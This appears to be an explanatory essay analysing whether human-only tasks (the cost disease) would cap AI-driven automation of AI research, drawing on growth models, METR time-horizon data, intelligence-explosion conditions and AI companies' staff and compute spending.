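| Ending: 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

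In the slow scenario, the three endings are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Whether some tasks will always need people determines the long-run outcome, but it makes almost no difference that anyone alive today would notice. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at the tasks they keep at a rate of 0.5%.

In the fast scenario, growth starts at 4.7% in 2020, more than twice the actual US rate, so it is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast. The predictions have also changed considerably within a few months. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that full automation would lead to infinite income in about two centuries. The March paper added the fast scenario, which moved the earliest date to before 2060.

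### Why the acceleration is slow

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in one number, Φ. When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero, growth runs away if Φ is above one. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where h is the 0.5% a year by which people improve, x is the automation rate and g is the economy's present growth rate of 3%, including population growth. The top of the fraction is the speed at which the human bottleneck loosens, and x/(1 − σ) is the same expression that gave 20% a year in the earlier example. For private business Φ comes out close to one (0.95 in the full calculation), and for computers at about 2.

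At σ = 0.3, Φ exceeds one when x is above 1.75% a year. ChatGPT's estimate of x for private business is 1.7%, which is too close to that threshold to tell whether the economy meets this condition for runaway growth.

Whether Φ is above one makes surprisingly little difference for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used σ = 0.5 and had Φ = 1.40, yet their rough formula still put infinite income 178 years away. Income per person in 2060 was 19% above the old trend, against 13% in the March version, which used σ = 0.3. The automation rate has a much larger effect. In the March version, moving from the private business scenario to the computer scenario, which more than doubles that rate, changes the 2060 figure from 13% to infinity.

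σ has since moved again. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, quotes a value of 0.2. This fits Charles Jones's new essay, where by Conversable Economist's account automating half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by 19%, exactly what the infinite-automation formula gives at σ = 0.2. Yet the fast scenario now reaches 13% growth in 2040, up from just under 10% in March. A lower σ should slow things down, so other parts of the calibration must have changed too.

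Bayesian Investor attributes most of the slow growth to σ, but I think the comparison above points more toward the automation rate, at least for σ between 0.3 and 0.5. Bayesian Investor also disagrees strongly with Jones and Tonetti about the automation rate. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect. Bayesian Investor expects AI and general-purpose robots to outperform people at every task needed for growth by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The Jones and Tonetti model should also give fast growth under these assumptions, so the disagreement is mostly about the model's inputs. The weakest step in Bayesian Investor's argument is the one from rapid gains on cognitive tasks to similar gains in physical work.

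Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, would change the model's structure:

- In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together. Companies can't aim research at the tasks that hold them up, although those are the ones where it would pay most.
- There is a single stock of ideas, so AI research that improves AI looks the same as any other research.
- There are no digital workers, whose numbers could grow quickly with investment in AI.
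- The parameters for how hard ideas are to find come from the past, and AI may change them.

Coey admits that extensions are much easier to list than to build. Adding digital workers who can do anything would also assume full automation, which is the point in dispute. The first objection seems the most serious for AI research. The cost disease makes human-only tasks expensive, and an AI company that notices this can assign its own researchers to automate them.

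### From an economy to a research team

The same arithmetic applies to a single team, but with different input values. The ceiling still rises at x/(1 − σ) a year, and if some tasks always need people, those people still end up limiting progress.

Charles Jones and Tonetti's automation rate is an average over work that includes rewiring old buildings and looking after patients with dementia, two tasks they expect to stay human for decades. Research in their model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so it can't be automated any sooner. AI research happens mostly on computers, so Bayesian Investor's doubtful step from thinking to physical work is hardly needed there. According to Anthropic, the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months of 2026. If that were the automated share, the human-only share would be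 halving about once a year, compared with once in 40 years for private business, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling would quadruple every year. It probably isn't the automated share, because AI can take on a larger part of the work by doing more of the same tasks, and people were still supervising, but the gap between the two rates is very large.

Deciding what to work on may remain a human task as more of research is automated. Charles Jones's working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

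A growing economy can build more machines, which lets capital grow faster than the rising number of effective researchers in the growth models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't, so only better software can raise its effective compute. In the example with x = 10% and σ = 0.5, effective compute would have to grow by more than 20% a year to keep up. If the ceiling quadrupled every year, the effective compute needed to stay near it would quadruple too.

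The models also differ on whether a fixed number of researchers can sustain growth. Aghion and colleagues get steady growth from a constant number of researchers because they assume that automation continues at a constant rate. Jones and Tonetti make automation depend on new ideas. When Φ is below one, their long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, and the 19% a year in the slow scenario comes from a population that grows by 1%. If n is zero, long-run growth is also zero, because progress in both ideas and automation eventually fades. In their model, a fixed team can therefore sustain long-run progress only if the feedback between ideas and automation is strong enough to sustain itself.

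## Can AI progress keep accelerating if the number of human researchers stays fixed?

Tadepalli argues that it can if AI takes over the remaining human-only tasks, and gets more research work out of the same chips, fast enough. In recent data, AI takes over tasks much faster than the model requires, while research work per chip grows at almost exactly the required rate. A shortage of AI labour is therefore a more likely obstacle than the cost disease. However, the data are limited, and the model leaves out the chips that companies use for experiments, which may matter more than either.

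### How better AI feeds back into research

Tadepalli starts from nearly the same equation as the growth models. A now stands for the level of AI technology, which rises each year by

δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times the research output. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and 1 − β equals φ in the growth models. AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

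Dividing by A gives the growth rate of AI technology:

δ × R^λ / A^β

Growth therefore accelerates only if R^λ rises faster than A^β. The number of researchers L and the stock of chips Z are both fixed, so all the extra research output has to come from better AI. It comes through two channels:

- Capability is the automated share of tasks. Each 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ%, so 1 − α = A^(−μ).
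- Efficiency is the research work a chip does on tasks that AI can already do. Each 1% rise in A raises it by η%, so effective compute X grows in proportion to A^η.

If μ is 0.75, a tenfold rise in A leaves 18% of tasks to people, and a hundredfold rise leaves 3%. The share never reaches zero, so AI never fully automates research in this model. Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the route to runaway growth when tasks are complements. Tadepalli shows that runaway growth also occurs if the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough.

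### Why both have to improve

The next table is for a team of 100 researchers whose chips can at first do the work of another 100, with σ = 0.5 and λ = β = 1. "Fast" means η = 1.5 or μ = 0.75, and "slow" means η = 0.5 or μ = 0.25. The entries give the growth rate of AI technology as a multiple of the starting rate.

| Level of AI technology (A) | Fast efficiency, slow capability | Fast capability, slow efficiency | Both fast |
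|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 16 |

When only efficiency improves quickly, the cost disease sets in. By the last row, the chips do the work of 3.2 million researchers, but people must still do 18% of the tasks. The team has reached 99.9% of its ceiling, and at competitive prices people would account for 99.9% of the cost. The ceiling still rises as AI learns new tasks, but not fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so growth slows toward zero.

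When only capability grows quickly, the team stays far below its ceiling. In the last row, AI can do 99.4% of the tasks, but the chips supply the work of only about 3,200 researchers, and spreading that work over more tasks doesn't increase it. Research output can never exceed L + X, the combined number of human and AI researchers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because without those gains the number of AI researchers is fixed, and a fixed population can't sustain exponential progress once ideas get harder to find.

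For any values of the exponents, Tadepalli reduces the two requirements to two "returns", both of which must exceed one:

efficiency return = λη / β

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The efficiency return is the number of times effective compute doubles when a team doubles its cumulative research, meaning all the research it has ever done. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles. If both returns are above one, each doubling of research makes the next one faster. If either is below one, growth eventually slows, and the smaller return determines long-run growth. The complementarity of tasks affects these returns only through the 1 − σ in the capability return.

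### What recent data imply

A has no natural units, so nobody can observe η, μ or β separately. But during steady growth, each return equals a ratio of growth rates that people can measure, at least roughly. Tadepalli states the growth rates as continuous yearly figures, so 0.69 means doubling every year.

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli measures research input by staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown by about 0.86 a year in log terms since late 2022, or somewhat more than doubled each year. Efficiency is harder to measure, and the estimate of its growth is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after allowing for better hardware, and the other half goes to three older estimates from training.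 The average is 0.92 a year, which gives a return of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The estimated return depends heavily on the choice of sources. One of the older estimates counts only algorithmic gains that don't depend on the scale of training, and comes to 0.09 a year. Excluding it raises the return to about 1.26. Published returns for other kinds of software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

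For capability there is no direct measure at all, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model development into 378 categories of task, weighted by staff time, but it publishes only totals. Tadepalli therefore builds an estimate from METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The calculation has four steps:

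1. Treat a task's length as its difficulty, and assume that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.
2. Work out what share of all working hours goes to tasks longer than a given length. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, which means that each doubling of the length cuts this share by the same fraction. In METR's set of tasks the fraction is about 60%, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human-only work.
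3. Multiply by how fast horizons grow. Since 2023 they have doubled every 131 days.
4. Keep only the 46% of that growth that another study attributes to better algorithms, since the rest came from more training compute, which a software explosion can't count on.

With σ = 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling elevenfold, while acceleration requires only a twofold rise.

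Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each drawing all six inputs at random from the ranges that published evidence supports. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. In 37%, only the capability condition held, so too little efficiency prevented an explosion. In 7%, only the efficiency condition held, so the cost disease was the sole obstacle, and in the remaining 7% neither held. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is firmer, because efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. At the central estimates, a regulator could rule out an explosion in this model by cutting the efficiency return by about 6%, while the same cut to the capability return would not prevent one.

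A return only slightly above one produces a slow explosion. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 5% in the long run. If that rule applied from today, with cumulative research initially growing at a rate of 0.86 a year, progress would take about 15 years to become ten times as fast. At a return of 1.5, it would take about two years. A draw can therefore count as an explosion in the simulation without years of advances happening within months.

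In Tadepalli's equations, A reaches infinity by a finite date whenever both returns exceed one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result depends on the choice of equation, and that other reasonable forms give growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord argues that, however large the gain from each round of the feedback loop, growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the time from one AI system to its successor shrinks toward zero. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs alone can now take three months or more. Ord also points out that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI workers of a given quality keeps growing, so these models give something like a lower bound on what smarter AI could do.

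### How little the task elasticity matters

Learning the true value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 45% for the true rate of efficiency progress. The simulations used a wide range for σ, from 0 to 0.83, because, as Tadepalli says, no estimate of σ for AI research exists, and the baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy.

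The capability return stays above one because AI takes over tasks so quickly in the calibration. Even with extreme complementarity (σ = 0, where 1 − σ is largest), the return falls by more than half but is still about 1.35. The next table repeats the calculation with other speeds of automation.

| Assumption about automation | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's baseline: horizons double every 131 days | 1.35 | 1.92 | 2.69 | 3.45 |
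| Horizons double every 3.6 months | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.22 | 4.12 |
| Horizons double every 196 days, the 2019–2025 average | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Baseline speed, but more of the work is in very long tasks | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.07 | 1.37 |

The bottom row uses the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the Pareto tail, where each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. In that row, progress accelerates only if σ is above roughly 0.47. So the cost disease argument against an explosion requires slow automation as well as strong complements. Jones and Tonetti's growth scenarios depended on the same thing.

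The 3.6-month doubling time in the second row is METR's newest figure, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It equals a growth rate of 2.31 a year, near the top of Tadepalli's range of 1.57 to 2.36, and raises the baseline capability return from 3.45 to 4.12. The chance of an explosion barely changes, because efficiency was the tighter constraint and this measurement doesn't affect it.

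Even the improvement in capability is less certain than it looks, because the faster trend may partly reflect faster growth in research input, which now includes a great deal of AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which staff numbers don't measure. If total research input were growing fourfold a year, the capability return at σ = 0 would fall back to one, and the efficiency return would be well below one unless efficiency progress had sped up too.

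The doubling time holds up fairly well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Only the growth rate enters the capability return, so this has little effect on Tadepalli's result, but it makes it hard to say where the ceiling is today. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that the post couldn't test and that might also change the trend.

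### Is a long task the same as a human-only task?

All the evidence on capability relies on task length as a crude proxy for what only people can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length made some of these tasks harder for the agent than others.

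METR's tasks are also cleaner than real research. They are self-contained, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. The people whose times served as the human baseline had little prior context, so a two-hour horizon refers to what a new hire could do in two hours, not what an experienced engineer on the project could do.

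Choosing which experiment to run next may take an expert ten minutes, so on Tadepalli's scale AI automated that task years ago. The November results reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggest otherwise. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

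This matters less if AI is some years behind on judgement but improving at a similar pace, since the capability return depends on the rate of improvement. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This suggests that AI judgement is behind but still improving, rather than stuck at a limit.

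It matters a great deal whether some judgement tasks can never be automated. Tadepalli's formula assumes that the human-only share of tasks shrinks forever at a constant rate, which Tadepalli concedes is a particularly important assumption. If the share instead stops at 3%, the capability return drops to zero and output again has a fixed ceiling. That ceiling would be 33 times the unaided team's output at σ = 0, 150 times at σ = 0.3 and about 1,100 times at σ = 0.5. Any of these would be an enormous temporary speed-up, but its size depends on the task elasticity, σ, which can't be inferred from the 2% figure.

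The Pareto tail also has a weakness, because Tadepalli fitted it to just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have a measured human time. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, so the calibration depends on the tail's shape beyond the longest task in the sample. Fitting the tail to the 27 tasks of one hour or more in the same data gives the pessimistic bottom row of the table.

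### The chips that run experiments

Every chip in Tadepalli's model runs AI researchers. Real companies also need chips for experiments, and the wait for those chips would be no shorter if AI labour became a hundred times cheaper overnight. Experiments could then limit progress as human-only tasks do in the cost disease. Tadepalli says the model does not cover this bottleneck.

The calibration allows a partial check, because Tadepalli's highest figure for the growth of research input, 1.15 a year, counts experiment compute as well as staff. Using it lowers the capability return to 2.6, still comfortably above 1, and the efficiency return to 0.80. With an efficiency return that low, AI progress fizzles out if chips and staff are both fixed. But this treats experiments only as one more contribution to past progress. Whether they would hold back a much larger AI workforce depends on how well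 labour can substitute for compute, and estimates of that disagree. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data would rule out a software explosion if the compute that experiments need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows yet whether it does.

### A loop with weak links

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same feedback loop without specifying a list of tasks. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements to the algorithms. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one changes by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities.

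Suppose 1% better algorithms raise AI's capabilities by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.4%. Through capabilities, then, 1% better algorithms raise the pace of discovery by 0.8%. Existing algorithms also directly affect the search for new ones. If this adds 0.3 percentage points, the total is 1.1%, and progress accelerates because the total exceeds 1%. With a total below 1%, progress would slow.

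A shortage of human labour weakens the link from capability to discovery. If AI can help with only some parts of research, each further improvement in AI adds less. For the earlier team of 100 researchers, the gain from each extra 1% of effective compute shrank almost to nothing. If the 0.4 in the loop falls to 0.2, the total drops from 1.1 to 0.7. So a loop can be strong enough to accelerate progress for a while, then weaken because of the progress it has produced.

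Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt" and give two ways it could happen. First, AI might speed up work on only part of the system. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI keeps reducing the cost of only one, the total cost can at most halve, which is Amdahl's law again. A spurt could end this way even if AI did all of the research labour, as long as it was better at improving some algorithms than others. Second, an algorithm might be near its natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. They expect the biggest boosts where checking a result costs little, as in speeding up the software that runs models, and smaller ones for new model designs, where checking costs more.

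### Nine per cent against fifteen

To see where AI stands now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is about one because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much better algorithms improve capabilities. At a fixed amount of training compute, 1% better algorithms add about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The third is how much each point adds to research effort, which nobody has measured. It would have to be more than about 15% for the product to exceed one.

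Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point above Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when measured gains from AI were around zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported working four times as fast with AI, which would be a gain of 9% per point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a ninefold speed-up.

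This is only an average, however, and later points are probably worth more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%. But research output depends on experiments as well as engineers' speed, which lowers the value of each point for research.

Newer evidence shows faster progress but leaves open whether the acceleration would sustain itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from the published version. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably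 accounts for most of the gain. Chips and staff were growing over the same period, so the doubling doesn't establish what would have happened with both held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the missing number from company accounts. If a company spends its research money efficiently, a point of capability is worth the share of that money spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how well smarter AI substitutes for more AI. An older study puts that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the loop is strong enough only if running AI researchers accounts for at least half of research spending, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. A rising human share of costs would therefore weaken the loop. The method probably understates the loop's strength, because it treats a smarter model as a larger workforce and leaves out tasks that AI learns to do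 for the first time.

### If the chips can grow

A company that keeps its research staff fixed can still add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Adding steady chip growth to Tadepalli's equations relaxes the efficiency condition. With an efficiency return of 0.8 and a capability return above one, progress no longer fades but settles into steady exponential growth. The capability condition stays the same, so if the capability return is below one, the ceiling rises too slowly and growth falls toward zero, however many chips the company adds. The cost disease therefore matters to a company that hopes to replace hiring with chips, even if it expects no explosion.

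Progress in AI can also fund those chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that feed each other, while higher economic output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research plus 5% automation of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

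The six-year figure doesn't address the cost disease, because it assumes full automation of software research and so removes the human-only tasks. The Davidson paper's more relevant finding is that explosive growth still occurs despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough in both hardware and software research. This agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition, which comes from a different model, and both leave open whether AI will take over tasks that fast. Chan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the Davidson paper, base their similar view on this finding.

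## Is the human share of AI research spending rising, and can compute replace researchers?

If the cost disease has reached AI research, companies should be bidding up researchers' pay and spending more on people relative to the AI systems that work alongside them. Pay has become very high, but nobody outside the companies can check the relative spending, because none of them publishes what it spends on running AI researchers. Published accounts only allow a comparison of spending on staff with spending on all compute. Staff account for roughly a quarter of the combined cost or less, and at Anthropic their share fell during 2026. These figures are compatible with the cost disease, even though it would seem to predict a rising staff share.

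### Why a falling staff share proves little

The cost disease predicts that people will take a rising share of spending on research labour, which includes both human researchers and the AI that could do their tasks. Their share of a laboratory's total budget can still fall, because AI companies also buy compute for experiments. Suppose a laboratory spends $40 million on staff, $10 million on running AI researchers and $50 million on experiments. A year later it spends $60 million, $10 million and $130 million. Staff have fallen from 40% to 30% of the total budget, but have risen from 80% to 86% of spending on research labour.

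Wider automation also lowers the human share, so in the growth models that share could hold steady or fall while people remained the bottleneck. Salaries probably change more slowly than chip orders, so a company that quadruples its chip budget in a year can record a lower staff share even if its researchers have become harder to do without.

A falling human share of research labour costs would be evidence against the cost disease only under narrow conditions. AI labour would have to get much cheaper while the automated share of tasks stayed constant, at a company whose researchers had already stopped doing the automated tasks. If the human share still fell, tasks would have to be easier to substitute for one another than the cost disease argument requires. No published accounts come close to providing the data for this test.

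### Staff and compute in company accounts

Researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models, according to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. This historical baseline excludes the rest of a company's research budget and dates from before AI did much of the work.

Experiments take most of the compute that companies devote to research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares total spending on research compute with the cost of the training runs that produced released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final runs. The figures for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased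 models.

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the company's figure drops to about 12%. The estimates also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending. The remainder combines several uses of compute and would include any that ran AI researchers.

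Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this comparison, also collected staff costs from the two Chinese companies' stock market filings. Anthropic's 2026 filing reports staff costs as well, but it combines compute for research with compute for serving customers.

| Company and period | Staff cost | Compute cost | What the compute is for | Staff share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
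| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $142 million | Research | 25% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $183 million | Research | 28% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $3.1 billion | $8.9 billion | Research and customers | 26% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.9 billion | Research and customers | 15% |

The Anthropic staff costs come from 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese-language summary of Business Insider's report on the filing. The first-half figure is the nine-month total of $4.8 billion minus the third-quarter figure. The compute costs come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and from *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. For the Chinese company MiniMax, Denain and Wu give almost the same compute cost, $141 million, for a period one quarter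 longer, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.

The MiniMax and Z.ai rows are the most useful because they separate research compute from other compute. If MiniMax spent its research money efficiently, as Cunningham and colleagues assume companies do, a staff share of 25% means that 10% more staff would have added about 2.5% to its research. If people were the only constraint, the gain would be close to 10%. But if the company misjudged its spending, the share reflects only what its managers believed. The staff totals also include people who do no research, and when tasks are very strong complements, a team can be close to its limit while people are still a small share of its costs.

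Anthropic's drop from 26% to 15% in a few months probably has little to do with research. According to Sacra, third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. Compute costs rose from roughly $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, and Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Staff costs fell from more than twice revenue in 2023 to 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, mostly because sales grew.

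The Anthropic figure's accuracy as a measure of research depends partly on how much of the company's compute went to research. Epoch AI's table includes a late-2025 projection, taken from press reports, in which about 60% went to research and the rest to customers. If that split still held in the first nine months of 2026, staff would account for 30% of combined spending on staff and research compute. If research's share of compute had fallen to 20%, staff would account for 56%. Excluding sales, legal and other non-research staff would lower both figures by an unknown amount. So we can't tell from the accounts whether the research staff share is now above or below the third that Cottier and colleagues estimated.

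Anthropic's full-year accounts for 2025 are even less helpful. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. These two figures show only that staff accounted for no more than 42% of the total.

### Growth in staff and chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic kept up that pace, growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to 杨, it had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, five times as many as at the end of 2024. Its compute spending grew faster, reaching 4.3 times the previous year's level over the first nine months of 2026.

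Hiring on this scale can hide a human bottleneck because it raises the limit on research output without any automation. But it can't go on for long, since four more years at that rate would take Anthropic past 200,000 employees, about three times as many as Meta has now. Before that point, the assumption of a fixed team will become much more accurate than it is today.

These headcounts cover everyone on the payroll, so they don't show whether a company is adding researchers or only expanding its sales force. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers separately from engineers. That would help a lot, since probably only a small part of the staff does the human-only tasks.

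### What researchers' pay can show

Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's average cost per employee is $106,920 a month, or about $1.3 million a year. In an extreme case, Meta reportedly recruited one researcher with a package worth more than $1 billion, who left after a year, in September 2026.

The cost disease predicts high pay for people who do tasks that AI can't, but high pay also has other explanations. About $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion in staff costs was stock. Without it, the average employee cost about $450,000 a year, including benefits and payroll tax. The value of stock awards depends on what investors think the company is worth, and Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. Enthusiasm about future profits can therefore raise measured pay even if the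 work hasn't changed.

Experiment compute gives companies another reason to pay researchers well. A researcher who gets 5% more out of a $1 billion annual experiment budget is worth about $50 million a year to the company, even if AI can do no research. That value grows with the budget. This effect raises pay at the same companies and in the same years as the cost disease does.

A better test would compare pay for different kinds of work. The cost disease predicts a widening pay gap between people who choose research directions and people who write code that AI now writes well. Payroll averages and press reports of a few very large offers can't show whether this gap is widening.

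### Chips against researchers, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the labour–compute elasticity from what companies bought. They assumed that a company does a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, the company uses more compute per researcher, and the elasticity determines how much more. At an elasticity of 2.58, for instance, compute per researcher rises sixfold when a researcher becomes twice as expensive relative to compute. The estimate is therefore the slope of a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices.

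They applied this to OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Google's DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They compared each company with itself over time, so that permanent differences between companies wouldn't distort the slope. The regression has 27 observations, one for each company and year, although the years they list add up to 25. The four ingredients vary a lot in quality:

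- For staff numbers they used PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't distinguish researchers from other employees.
- Wages come from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018. For the rest they relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- For the price of compute they took the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for how much computing a dollar bought.
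- They had no direct data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they set research compute at a third of training compute for every company in every year.

The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu also estimated a second version. A company learns most from experiments close in size to the models it plans to build, and those models keep growing, so this version replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers are needed in fixed proportions.

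The two versions give different answers because a different input becomes relatively more expensive in each. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of computing halves, and compute per employee rises sixfold. Researchers have become twice as expensive relative to compute, and the company has shifted heavily towards compute, so the elasticity is about 2.6. Now suppose the largest training runs grew eightfold over the same period. A frontier-size experiment then costs four times as much, and the company can run only three quarters as many per employee. Researchers have become much cheaper relative to experiments, but the company has barely shifted towards researchers, so the same purchases imply an elasticity of about 0.2.

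In both readings, spending on compute per employee has tripled and the staff share has fallen. In the second, the fall is a kind of cost disease, because experiments become more expensive and take up more of the budget. This is another reason not to treat a falling staff share as evidence for a software intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different data and methods:

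| Check | Counting compute | Counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of pricing compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using only wage differences that follow local pay levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the second column but less clearly true of the first. With compute priced differently, the elasticity falls below one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value of one. So the evidence for strong substitution depends on which compute price is used, and outsiders have to guess at that price.

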